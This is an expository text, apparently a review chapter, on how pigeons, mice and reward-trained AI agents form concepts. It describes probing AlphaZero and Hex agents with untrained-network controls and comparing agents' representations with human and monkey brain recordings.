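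### A helpful cue that people could do without

In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026) had both species sort ultrasound videos of beating hearts into normal and abnormal. The main difference is that an abnormal heart contracts less. In some videos, a neural network had marked the left ventricle, the chamber that matters for the diagnosis, with a red overlay that grew and shrank with it.

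The 125 students found this difficult. After 300 videos, 16 of the 63 students trained without the overlay were at least 60% correct on both categories, compared with 28 of the 62 trained with it. Twelve of those 28 then saw videos without the red overlay. Their accuracy fell but stayed above chance, even for hearts they had not seen before.

Four pigeons trained with the overlay until they were 70% correct on both categories, which took between 42 and 90 daily sessions. They also sorted new videos with the overlay better than chance. When the researchers removed the overlay from hearts the birds had already learned to sort, the birds mostly chose "normal", so they scored slightly higher than before on normal hearts and below chance on abnormal ones. The researchers then faded the overlay by a tenth at a time, moving to the next step once a bird had been 70% correct for three days in a row.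 Only one bird reached the videos with no overlay, and it failed to reach 70% on them.

The comparison with the students is not quite fair to the pigeons. The students had read instructions saying they were judging hearts, and the test counted only those who had learned the task. No pigeons trained on the plain videos from the start, so those videos may have been too hard for them to see properly. But the pigeons had passed the usual test with new examples, and that result did not predict how they would do without the red overlay.

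### What animals learn without reward

Sotala argues that concepts are tools for getting reward. If so, most of the change in an animal's brain during a rewarded task should depend on the reward. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) checked this in mice. The mice ran through virtual corridors with different wall textures while the researchers recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex. Some mice got water in one corridor and learned to tell it from the others. Other mice saw the same corridors without reward.

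Most of the changes in the rewarded mice's neurons during learning also appeared in the unrewarded mice, which weakens them as evidence for Sotala's view. One clear exception was a signal anticipating the reward, in the front part of the higher visual areas, which only the rewarded mice had. Mice that had already seen the textures without reward also learned a later task faster.

Soto and Wasserman suggest that pigeons learn categories mostly by getting better at using information their visual system already provides, with little change to the visual system itself. Animals also group things by appearance even when this loses them food. Pigeons that get food for only some of the pictures in a category at first peck just as much at the others. Smith and colleagues describe a macaque that had to learn two families of shapes, each including exceptions that looked like members of the other family.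 The monkey still had not learned the four exceptions after 15,000 attempts.

These results weaken the claim that reward creates an animal's categories, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that reward determines which available categories the animal acts on. How far this applies to artificial agents depends largely on how they learned to see. A deep Q-network starts with random connections and learns almost entirely from reward, so it lacks most of what the mice and pigeons brought to their tasks. An agent that also learned to predict its observations is more like the mice.

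### The case for real concepts in animals

Herrnstein and Loveland were confident that their pigeons had learned a concept, and wrote that an animal will easily form "a broad and complex concept" if its circumstances require one. A sceptic can reply that the photographs did not require one, since the pigeons could have sorted them by a few visual elements. Pusch and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review of the avian brain. They use "category" for things that look alike in some way and "concept" for things grouped by something else, such as having the same consequences.

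Some evidence from pigeons meets that stricter standard. Soto and Wasserman describe experiments in which pigeons learned to give the same response to two kinds of object that look nothing alike, such as people and chairs. When the birds then learned something new about one kind, they applied it to the other without further training. Soto and Wasserman acknowledge that the theory of elements and links can't explain this, because the two kinds of object share too few elements. The birds seem to have formed a common representation for everything that called for the same response.

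This is the best evidence from animals for Sotala's view, because the groups depend on what their members lead to. It is weaker evidence that such groups will match human concepts, because pigeons form the same kind of common representation for sets of pictures that an experimenter has put together arbitrarily. An animal can therefore have a real concept, in the sense of a grouping it uses for new learning, that makes no sense to a person who doesn't know how the experimenter gave out the food.

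Pigeons can also learn relations. In a 1988 experiment, birds trained on 152 pairs of pictures a day learned to judge whether the two pictures in a pair were the same or different. They could also do this with new pictures, but birds trained on a much smaller set could not. Judging whether the pictures matched would have given the right answer on every training pair in both sets, but only the larger set made learning the relation easier than memorising the pairs.

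Another reply is that people learn in much the same way. They also fail to learn a category when they have already memorized the answers, and nobody concludes that they have no concepts. This is a fair point about pigeons' minds, but it doesn't help predict what a particular pigeon will do when a familiar cue disappears. The heart videos show that a person and a bird can respond differently to such a change even when both have learned the task.

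### Designs that carry over to artificial agents

Several of these methods need nothing from the animal except its choices, so they work equally well on an agent whose network is closed to inspection. The most useful is the conflict test, in which an experimenter builds cases where the intended cue and a suspected substitute call for different actions. Removing the suspected cue, as with the red overlay, is easier to arrange but harder to interpret, because the agent may fail just because the scene looks unfamiliar. (Researchers have begun to run both kinds of test on game-playing agents, using altered versions of the games.)

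The experimenter has to suspect a cue before building such a test, and the agent's mistakes can suggest one. In the experiments on trees, water and the woman, the pigeons agreed with one another much more about the pictures without the target than about those with it. When several learners respond wrongly to the same picture, it probably contains a cue they all use.

An agent's score on a categorization task is not evidence that it has the concept if a much simpler learner can match that score. Baboons have learned to sort written words from nonwords, but the task may not require any grasp of spelling. *Are baboons learning "orthographic" representations?* describes a simple network that received only the orientation and contrast of small parts of the image and learned by the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The network's predicted accuracy reached perfection after very little training.

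Castro and colleagues gave the pigeons food for either choice during tests, so the pigeons could not learn the answer from them. With an artificial agent, researchers can switch learning off during tests. They can also train several copies from different random starting points and report each copy's result instead of the average. If the copies behave like the six pigeons, some will follow the intended cue and others won't, and the developer will need to know which kind they are deploying.

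## Reading named concepts out of the network

The pigeon experimenters could observe little more than pecks. With an artificial agent, researchers can record the activity of every unit in the network and look for a particular concept in that activity, usually by training a separate probe for each layer.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study of this kind for reward-trained agents. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. A network trained on labelled photographs may contain human concepts because people supplied the labels, but AlphaZero never saw a human game, which is why *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls it an ideal test.

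### How to build a probe

The researcher first writes a function that gives the concept's value in any position. For "bishop pair", it returns 1 if the player to move has one bishop on the light squares and another on the dark squares, and 0 otherwise. For a vaguer concept such as king safety, it returns a score. McGrath and colleagues took 93 functions from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten rules for judging positions, and wrote another 116 themselves. Many of these are variants of one another, such as versions for each player or for different phases of the game.

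The next step is to run the network on many positions and record one layer's activity for each position. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 units. The researchers trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games and tested it on up to 30,000 others.

If z is the layer's activity, the probe is a weighted sum,

g(z) = w·z + b,

with one weight in w for each unit and a constant b. (For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the sum into a probability.) Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimise

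(1/N) Σₙ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where cₙ is the concept's true value in position n. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, so that the probe has to read the concept from relatively few units, and λ sets its strength. The network itself stays fixed throughout.

The score comes from the positions kept for testing. For numerical concepts it is

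r² = 1 − Σₙ (cₙ − g(zₙ))² / Σₙ (cₙ − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0. On that scale, 75% correct is 0.5. They then repeated the process for every layer, and for copies of the network saved at different points in training. This gives a grid of scores for each concept, from which one can see when and where it becomes readable.

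A high score means that the layer arranges the information so that a weighted sum can pick out the concept, not that the network has added information. The input already contains everything the concept function needs, so the probe has to be simple. A powerful enough probe could compute king safety from the board alone, and its score would then reflect what the probe can compute instead of what the agent computes.

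### The untrained network as a control

A probe score of 0.9 means little without a baseline. Running the same probe on the raw input shows how much was readable before the network processed it. Running it on a network of the same design with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the design alone. Training the probe on shuffled labels shows whether it can score well just by fitting noise.

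Suppose someone wants to know whether a Pong agent has learned to compare the positions of the ball and the paddle. They probe for the concept "the ball and the paddle are in the same half of the screen". Let x be 1 if the ball is in the top half and −1 if it is in the bottom half, and let y be the same for the paddle. A probe given only x and y can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which gives a score of 0.5 if all four are equally common. The probe on the trained agent's hidden layer scores 1, so the agent seems to have learned the comparison.

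Now take a network that has never been trained, with two hidden units whose weights are random:

h₁ = max(0, 0.5x + 0.8y) and h₂ = max(0, −0.7x − 0.4y).

| Ball | Paddle | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Same half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Top | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Bottom | Top | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |
| Bottom | Bottom | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Yes |

A probe that outputs "yes" whenever h₁ + h₂ is above 0.85 is always correct, so the untrained network also scores 1. The trained agent's score is therefore not evidence that the agent learned anything about this concept from training. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem, because a probe trained on shuffled labels would fail on new frames with either network.

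With different random weights, two units might not have worked, but real networks have hundreds or thousands of units. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that with enough random features, a weighted sum can recover almost any reasonably smooth property of the input. In their simulation, about 100 units in an untrained network were enough to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly.

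The same thing happens with real agents. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network trained with a reward for drug-likeness to assemble molecules from purchasable ingredients. The probes could read chemical properties such as polarity and size from the network's activity, but they did essentially as well on every property with an untrained network of the same design. For drug-likeness, the two networks' probe scores were within 0.005 of each other. The researchers concluded that the properties were readable because of how the network takes in a molecule's atoms and bonds, and that the scores were not evidence of chemical knowledge.

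Variables can also be read fairly well from untrained networks in Atari games. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) used the source code of 22 games to label 308 variables, such as the positions of balls and enemies. In Breakout, always guessing the most common value scored 0.17 out of 1, an untrained network scored 0.51, and a network trained directly on the labels scored 0.94. If a trained Breakout agent scored 0.55, comparing it only with guessing would greatly overstate how much training had helped.

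### What AlphaZero's network contained

AlphaZero's results mostly hold up in these comparisons. For many concepts, scores were low for the raw board and the untrained network, and stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically increased over about the first ten layers and then levelled off. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines all its other scores, reached an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 steps. Probes could also detect whether the player was in check, whether the opponent's queen could be captured, and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Detecting the checkmate threat suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead, before the program's separate search procedure explores possible continuations.

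Some increases reflect a change in how the network arranges information that was already readable from the board. The probe could read the number of pieces each side has straight from the board, but it could read the difference in material only after training. A difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so an unrestricted probe could have read it from the board as well. McGrath and colleagues explain that the sparsity penalty prevented this by limiting the probe to a small part of the input. The rising score in this case shows that training gathered the information into fewer units.

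The probes did worst on concepts about pawns. For example, they scored low even at their peak on the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop, and on a few concepts they scored close to zero everywhere. Stockfish's general score for threats was also hard to read, although specific threats, such as the capture of a queen, were easy. Its scores for threats and for material became less readable in the later layers of the trained network. The network may use this information early and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. AlphaZero may also weigh threats differently from Stockfish.

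The probe's largest errors support the idea that the two programs judge some positions differently. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. The prediction was too favourable to White in 12 of them, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to allow for a capture that is about to happen, because its search follows a series of captures to its end, but AlphaZero's network does because its search can stop halfway through an exchange.

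The researchers also tried using a few human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. When they used only the numbers of pieces, the weights after 128,000 training steps approached the values that beginners learn, such as a rook being worth about five pawns. Material mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, had not seen these results when he compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero and described much the same order. The evidence connecting these concepts to how AlphaZero plays is only correlational.

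Networks with similar concept scores can still choose different moves. A second training run produced similar scores, but in the version McGrath and colleagues published in 2022, the trained networks favored different replies to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the four runs gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, and the other two gave a different reply 89–93%. Many experts today consider the two replies equally good, so neither preference is a mistake, but no one could have predicted from the concept scores alone which reply a given network would favor.

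### Smaller boards

Few outsiders can repeat this work, since DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's network and training a similar one takes enormous computing power. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, built a version that needs less computing power, with boards of 4×5 and 6×6 squares. There are no archives of human games on such boards, so they took positions from games between their own agents. They tested four concepts: being ahead in material, a threat of checkmate, a threat to the opponent's queen, and being in check. They used 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each.

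Concepts were readable in both agents after training, and the probes scored about 0 on random labels. But on the 6×6 board, material and the checkmate threat were readable even before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and to connections that carry the input forward past each layer. The final scores for these two concepts are therefore much weaker evidence of learning than the scores for the other two.

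The probe detected only a weak representation of being in check in the 4×5 agent, even though the agent seemed to have learned to play perfectly. Nearly all its games were draws, which is the result of best play. The researchers had expected check to be important because it limits the legal moves. They suggest that representing it was less necessary on such a small board. Alternatively, the network may have stored it in a form the probe couldn't read. Either way, strong play doesn't show that an agent has a readable representation of a basic concept that human beginners learn.

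### Encoded and used in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared what an agent encodes with what it can use. They studied AlphaZero agents that another researcher, Andy Jones, had trained to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The study covered nine concepts taught to human players. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Another is the dead cell, an empty cell that can't affect the result, no matter who fills it.

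For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. In the boards without the concept, they kept the number of pieces the same but moved the important ones to random places, so a probe could not succeed just by counting pieces. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the rearranged ones. Two concepts involving play along the edge of the board were easy to detect even on the rearranged boards, so their selectivity was low.

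To test whether the agent used the concepts, the researchers built 100 positions per concept in which the agent would win if it played the moves the concept calls for and lose otherwise. For dead cells, they tested whether the agent avoided filling them as play continued.

By the end of training, the agent encoded the concepts that help to connect pieces and used them to win. It did worse on dead cells and on captured cells, a related concept for cells that one player already effectively controls. The probes detected these concepts less well, and the agent made pointless moves in about a quarter of the tests. The reward helps to explain this, as the theory of state abstraction would lead us to expect. The agent gets the same reward for a quick win as for a slow one, so once it is clearly winning, a wasted move doesn't reduce its reward. In one such position, it took more moves than necessary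 in 49 of 100 continuations.

Performance on the tests of use also began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues think the agent's search procedure found the right moves first, and the network then learned the concepts by imitating the search. At that stage, someone who probed only the network would have underestimated what the whole program could do.

The study doesn't show that the agent used the particular activity the probes read. The researchers point out that they never checked whether failing to recognise a concept on a board led to a mistake there. Every test of use also required the agent to stop an opponent who was about to win. An agent that had learned only to do that might have passed many of the tests, though the scores of the agent in the study did differ somewhat between concepts.

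### Where probing stands now

Probing is now routine in reinforcement learning research, but the quality of the controls varies. *CORA* (2026) describes agents that had to remember whether their target was a ball or a key, and compares the probe's accuracy with the 51.6% it would get by always predicting "ball". *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses stricter controls, including shuffled targets, a comparison of linear and nonlinear probes, and whole episodes kept out of the training data. Holding out whole episodes matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe tested on frames next to those it trained on could succeed by memorising them.

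Recent results also show how much a score depends on which episodes the researcher includes. *ALER* (2026) reports probes of an agent in a maze where it had to remember a cue and apply several rules to it. Probes of the agent's hidden state scored 0.98 for the cue but only 0.70 for the turn the agent should take. Training and testing the probe only on successful episodes raised the second score to 0.87. So the agent usually remembered the cue even when it did not work out what to do with it. Averaging over all episodes would hide that difference, which someone investigating a failure needs to know about.

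If an agent starts from a network that has already learned something else, the most useful comparison is with that network just before reward training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) makes this comparison for a small language model trained by reward on a board game. A linear probe for the strategic situation scored 0.686 before the reward training and 0.684 after it, where 0.5 is guessing. The model had therefore learned what the probe could read about strategy before it received any reward.

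Concepts can become harder to read as training continues. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), probes for an agent's current subgoal became less accurate once the network they read had trained for more than 100,000 steps. An overseer who finds a concept in an early version of an agent should therefore test for it again in later versions.

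Kutluozen and colleagues propose stricter tests than a high probe score. One test predicts the network's activity from the concepts and measures how much of the activity they account for. In their simulation, a linear probe read the two hidden variables perfectly from two trained networks, but the variables accounted for 99% of the variation in one network's activity and 78% in the other's. In an untrained network, they accounted for about 20%. Another test trains a probe on one visual style and applies it to another. Six large image networks fell between the untrained and the fully linear cases. These tests measure the geometry of a network's activity more than whether a probe can read a concept from it, so a low score does not prove that a concept is missing.

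### Objections and replies

A probe can score well by detecting a feature that is only correlated with the concept. In human chess games, the player with more material usually wins, so a probe for material could score fairly well using a feature that tracks who is winning. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It helps to include positions where the concept and the correlated feature differ, as in the conflict tests with animals, or to match the positive and negative examples closely, as Lovering and colleagues did. Testing on new positions alone doesn't solve the problem, just as new photographs didn't with the pigeons. Neither remedy is always possible. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so one concept can't change without the other.

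McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, so their results might not hold for positions that people rarely reach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that another chess network has a rating of 2750 in ordinary chess, about the level of a top grandmaster, but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Although that network is not AlphaZero, its weaker play in Chess960 is a good reason to test probes on unusual positions before relying on them.

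A concept may also be spread over many units. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the evidence for concepts in single units weak, but leaves open that networks store them in a distributed way. Probes can combine many units, but the sparsity penalty makes widely spread concepts harder to read. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a capturable queen by activity at the queen's own square. A sparse probe might read only the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest. They suggest this as one reason for the low scores on threats and pawns. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing. A more flexible probe would help, but it might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network.

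Freiesleben also requires that the agent use the concept, which probing alone cannot show. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how researchers have tested for use in language models by removing the direction the probe found. Researchers have also followed probes of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with interventions of this general kind. Defenders of probing can reply that it was never meant to show use, and that it helps researchers find where in the network to intervene.

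Finally, a researcher can probe only for concepts that someone has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which reports teaching new concepts to grandmasters, criticises earlier work for viewing the machine through human knowledge. McGrath and colleagues had already begun to address this problem with non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a layer's activity down into a fixed number of recurring patterns without using labels. They extracted 36 patterns from each of the 20 layers.

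Some of these patterns were easy to recognise, such as one in the first layer that marked short diagonal moves and one in the third that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could reach each square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. The scores for human concepts had also levelled off or begun to fall in these layers, so the study gives the least information about the part of the network closest to the choice of move.

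## Comparing the agent's representations with human brains

Unlike probing, comparing a network with a human brain doesn't require a list of concepts defined in advance. If the two respond to the same game screens in similar ways, the network may organise the game much as people do, perhaps in ways nobody has put into words. Most of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. These changes are a slow and indirect sign of neural activity.

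A network's units don't correspond to a brain's voxels, so researchers can't compare their activity directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead measures how similar the responses to different situations are within the network and within the brain, then compares the two sets of similarities. An encoding model learns to predict the voxels' activity from the units' activity.

### Four moments of Pong

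Take four frames of Pong in which the ball is coming towards the agent:

- **A:** the ball is high and the paddle is in line with it.
- **B:** the ball is high and the paddle is out of line.
- **C:** the ball is low and the paddle is in line.
- **D:** the ball is low and the paddle is out of line.

Suppose one layer of the agent's network has two units, and their activity is (8, 3) for A, (1, 4) for B, (7, 1) for C and (1, 0) for D. The first unit is active when the agent is in position to return the ball, and the second is more active when the ball is high. The dissimilarity of two frames is the distance between their patterns of activity. For A and B, it is

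√((8 − 1)² + (3 − 4)²) = √50 ≈ 7.1.

Repeating this for every pair gives the agent's *dissimilarity matrix*. The numbers in brackets rank the pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6).

| Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7.1 (5) | 2.2 (1) | 7.6 (6) |
| B | | 0 | 6.7 (4) | 4.0 (2) |
| C | | | 0 | 6.1 (3) |
| D | | | | 0 |

Now suppose a person sees the same frames in a scanner. For brain activity, the usual dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns of voxels. An invented result might look like this:

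| Brain region | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 (1) | 0.7 (3) | 0.9 (5) |
| B | | 0 | 1.0 (6) | 0.8 (4) |
| C | | | 0 | 0.3 (2) |
| D | | | | 0 |

The brain region mostly groups frames by the height of the ball, while the agent mostly groups them by whether it is in position. The last step is to compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

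where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The six differences are 4, −2, 1, −2, −2 and 1, and their squares add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/210 ≈ 0.14. A score of 1 would mean that both matrices put the pairs in the same order, and a score near 0 that the orders are unrelated. Using ranks avoids having to assume that a distance of 7.1 in the network corresponds to any particular distance in the brain.

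The score depends heavily on how strongly each unit responds. If the second unit's activity were three times as large, ρ would rise from 0.14 to 0.54. The layer would carry the same information, and the agent would play identically if the next layer's connections from that unit were a third as strong.

### Predicting voxels from units

An encoding model predicts the activity y of one voxel as a weighted sum of the network's features,

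y(t) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(t − lag),

where xᵢ is the activity of feature i and the lag allows for the blood's response, which takes about five seconds. Researchers choose the weights using part of the recording, usually with a penalty on large weights (*ridge regression*), and then test the predictions on the rest. They report either the correlation r between predicted and recorded activity or R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

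This is much like a probe, except that the target is a voxel instead of a concept. The regression can give the useful features large weights and the others weights near zero. In the Pong example, the second unit alone would predict much of the activity of a voxel that tracks the ball's height, even though the RSA score for the whole layer is only 0.14. Tripling that unit's activity would make little difference, because its weight could shrink to match.

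A good encoding score therefore shows that the network contains information related to a brain region's activity, but not that the network gives that information the same prominence as the brain does. RSA comes closer to measuring that prominence. Encoding models need the same controls as probes, including a comparison with an untrained network.

### The same network under different objectives

Halvagal and colleagues found differences between two algorithms that both learn from reward. Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs emerge from supervised, unsupervised, and reinforcement learning*, compared reward with other kinds of training, which helps show whether reward training itself produces unusual representations. They started with a simulated rodent that had learned from reward to climb out of a valley, jump over gaps, search a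 maze and tap an orb twice with the right interval between taps.

The researchers trained seven other types of network on images from the rodent's point of view. Each had the same design as the visual part of the rodent's network. Four types learned from labels to predict the reward, name the task, estimate the rodent's orientation or do all three. The other three learned without labels, by reconstructing images or judging whether two images were consecutive. The researchers then showed every network 2,048 new images and compared the dissimilarity matrices at four layers.

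The reward-trained network was on average the least similar to the others, especially in the first three layers. Its closest matches were mostly the networks trained to identify the task, which suggests that the rodent used vision partly to recognise its current task. Untrained networks were fairly similar to many of the trained ones, so much of the geometry came from the network's design.

Most pairs of images produced almost unrelated patterns of activity in the reward-trained network. Each unit responded to relatively few images, and the activity varied in many independent ways. Capturing 85% of the variation in the last layer took 22 dimensions, compared with one to seven for the networks trained on labels and five to eleven for those trained without labels.

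This variety does not seem to come from controlling a body with 38 dimensions of movement. A network trained to predict the rodent's next movement from vision alone did very badly, and one that also received information about the body's position learned not to use vision at all. The researchers concluded that the rodent probably uses vision to identify goals and guide behaviour over longer periods.

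Lindsay and colleagues compared all their networks with recordings from five areas of mouse visual cortex. The second layer of the reward-trained network gave the best average match in every area. However, they had only one reward-trained network, against three copies of each other type, and some copies of the network that judged consecutive images did better than it did. The reward-trained network had also learned as part of a larger system with memory and a sense of the body, so reward may not explain all the difference.

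### Six people and a deep Q-network

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space representations* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues scanned six people for four and a half hours each while they played Pong, Space Invaders and the driving game Enduro. They trained a DQN on each game, without any human data, and then fed it the frames the players had seen. A simple classifier could use the DQN's hidden layers to tell which of two directions a player was moving with 84% accuracy in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing.

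For Pong, the researchers also labelled the positions of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball in every frame. The dissimilarity matrix for these labels correlated at 0.53 with the DQN's third layer and 0.55 with its fourth, but only 0.058 with the raw pixels. The later layers therefore group frames by where things are much more than the pixels do, though this comparison doesn't involve brain data. Frames with everything in the same place also have the same value, so a network that grouped frames purely by value might correlate somewhat with the labels too.

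In all six players, dissimilarity matrices from recordings of visual, parietal and motor areas correlated significantly with those for the labels and for the DQN's third and fourth layers. The researchers excluded pairs of moments from the same day, which might have looked alike just because they came from the same session.

Their encoding model used 100 features from each of the DQN's four hidden layers. It predicted activity best along the dorsal visual pathway, which runs from the back of the brain to the parietal lobe and helps guide movement. For all but one player, it did better than models based on button presses, compressed pixels, a DQN trained on another game, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the screen.

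Comparing individual filters in the DQN's third layer with brain activity gives more evidence about concepts. The layer has 64 filters, each of which responds to one kind of pattern wherever it appears on the screen. In Pong, the filters with the most information about the ball and paddles were also the best at predicting brain activity. In Enduro, a filter that responded to cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors for every player, while one that responded to the score display was among the worst for five of the six. The score display changes whenever the player earns a reward but doesn't help with steering. Features learned by the same reward-trained network therefore varied widely in how well they matched the players' brains.

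Enduro's scenery also changes from day to night and from sun to snow and fog, which barely affects how people drive. Parietal areas tended to match the filters that were insensitive to these changes more than early visual areas did. Yet most of the DQN's filters still carried information about the weather.

### Object categories in the monkey brain

The brain separates object categories such as "car" and "chair" most clearly in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the end of the ventral visual pathway, rather than in the dorsal pathway. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021) compared reward-trained networks with electrode recordings from macaque IT.

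Researchers trained six DQNs on different tasks in the shooting game Doom, and two networks of nearly the same design to classify images. They then used each network to predict how neurons responded to still pictures. The recordings covered 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, early areas that respond to features such as edges and textures, as well as 88 in the intermediate area V4 and 168 in IT. In V1 and V2, two of the DQNs did about as well as the better classifier. In V4 and IT, both classifiers did better than all six DQNs.

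The better classifier had an advantage, because the researchers had trained it on objects and textures chosen to resemble the test pictures. They had trained the other on a simpler set of photographs, and it predicted V1 and V2 less well than an untrained network did, but it still predicted V4 and IT better than every DQN. This is some evidence that learning to name objects produces more brain-like object categories than learning to earn points in Doom. But the difference could be due to the game's crude graphics rather than the reward, since no DQN was trained on photographs.

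### How much of the match comes from training

*Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding* (Paugam and colleagues, 2026), a later study of people playing Super Mario Bros., included an untrained network, which Cross and colleagues had not tested. Its result is less favorable to reward training. Five people each spent about 15 hours in the scanner. The researchers trained one network design on game frames in three ways: by reward, using PPO; by imitating a player's button presses; and by reproducing the features that a large photo classifier computed from the screen.

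Reward training gave the best predictions of brain activity, followed by imitation, the visual task and no training. This order held for nearly every player and layer, but the paper reports gaps of less than one percentage point of R². One of its reviewers put the gain from training at one to two points, and noted that the untrained network already explained 6% or 7% of the variation. The networks also predicted activity in the same parts of the brain. For any one player, the maps of prediction accuracy from two networks had an average correlation of 0.97.

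The researchers suggest that random features do well because the game builds every scene from a small set of fixed images. A particular combination of pixels reliably goes with a jump, so a network can register jumps without learning anything about them. A reviewer also raised the possibility that the trained networks had not trained for long enough. Training did have some effect, since the reward-trained network predicted brain activity better as it got further in the game.

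Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, predicted brain activity in the same players from a trained network, an untrained network, and the raw contents of the game console's memory, which hold the full state of the game but involve no learning. The memory contents predicted brain activity almost as well as the trained network did. R² reached about 0.3 in the best-predicted areas with all three.

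The predictions got much worse on two levels that the researchers had kept out of training. For most players and models, the drop was larger than any difference between the models. Predictions from the untrained network, which had never learned any level, also got worse, so the reward-trained agent's representations alone probably don't explain the drop, even though that agent played the new levels poorly. The researchers had fitted the regression to recordings from the other 20 levels, so it may have relied on details specific to them. A reviewer also pointed out that the two new levels may be unusual.

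### Agents that know about objects and rules

*The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023) used an agent that represents objects and rules explicitly to study people as they learned unfamiliar games. Such an agent might start with several theories about what happens when the player touches a green square, and drop those that prove wrong. The researchers found signs of these theories in the prefrontal cortex, and signs of theory updates there and in visual areas. The agent's theories also predicted brain activity better than a version of DQN did.

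The DQN may not have been a fair comparison. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found seven errors in its code, one of which limited the agent's random exploration to two of its six actions. When they repeated the comparison, the theory-based agent still had the higher correlation with brain activity in 19 of 23 regions. But both agents' correlations were below 0.01, so the absolute difference was tiny.

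Botos and colleagues then tested seven language-based reasoning models, which learn mostly from text and write out their reasoning before they answer, using recordings from 21 of the people in the same dataset. The researchers gave each model a text description of every position, including the colour and location of each object, and recorded the model's internal activity before it wrote a reply. In visual cortex, the strongest models predicted brain activity with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10. The best reward-trained baseline, EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, stayed below 0.015. The paper describes the advantage as an order of magnitude, but we can only conclude from these figures that the correlations were at least about five to seven times higher.

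The language models matched the brain mainly through their representations of the current position, and their advantage doesn't seem to come from reasoning about the rules. Their scores hardly changed when the researchers gave them the true rules, and fell only modestly when 90% of the history of earlier positions was removed. The models had never trained on these games, so they must have acquired those representations elsewhere, whereas the DQN had to learn everything from the games.

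### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Brain recordings | What the networks received | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross and colleagues | Six people playing Atari games | Pixels | None |
| Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues | Macaques viewing pictures | Pixels | Yes |
| Tomov and colleagues | People learning new games | Pixels for DQN, objects and rules for the theory-based agent | None |
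| Paugam and colleagues | Five people playing Super Mario Bros. | Pixels | Yes, and close behind |
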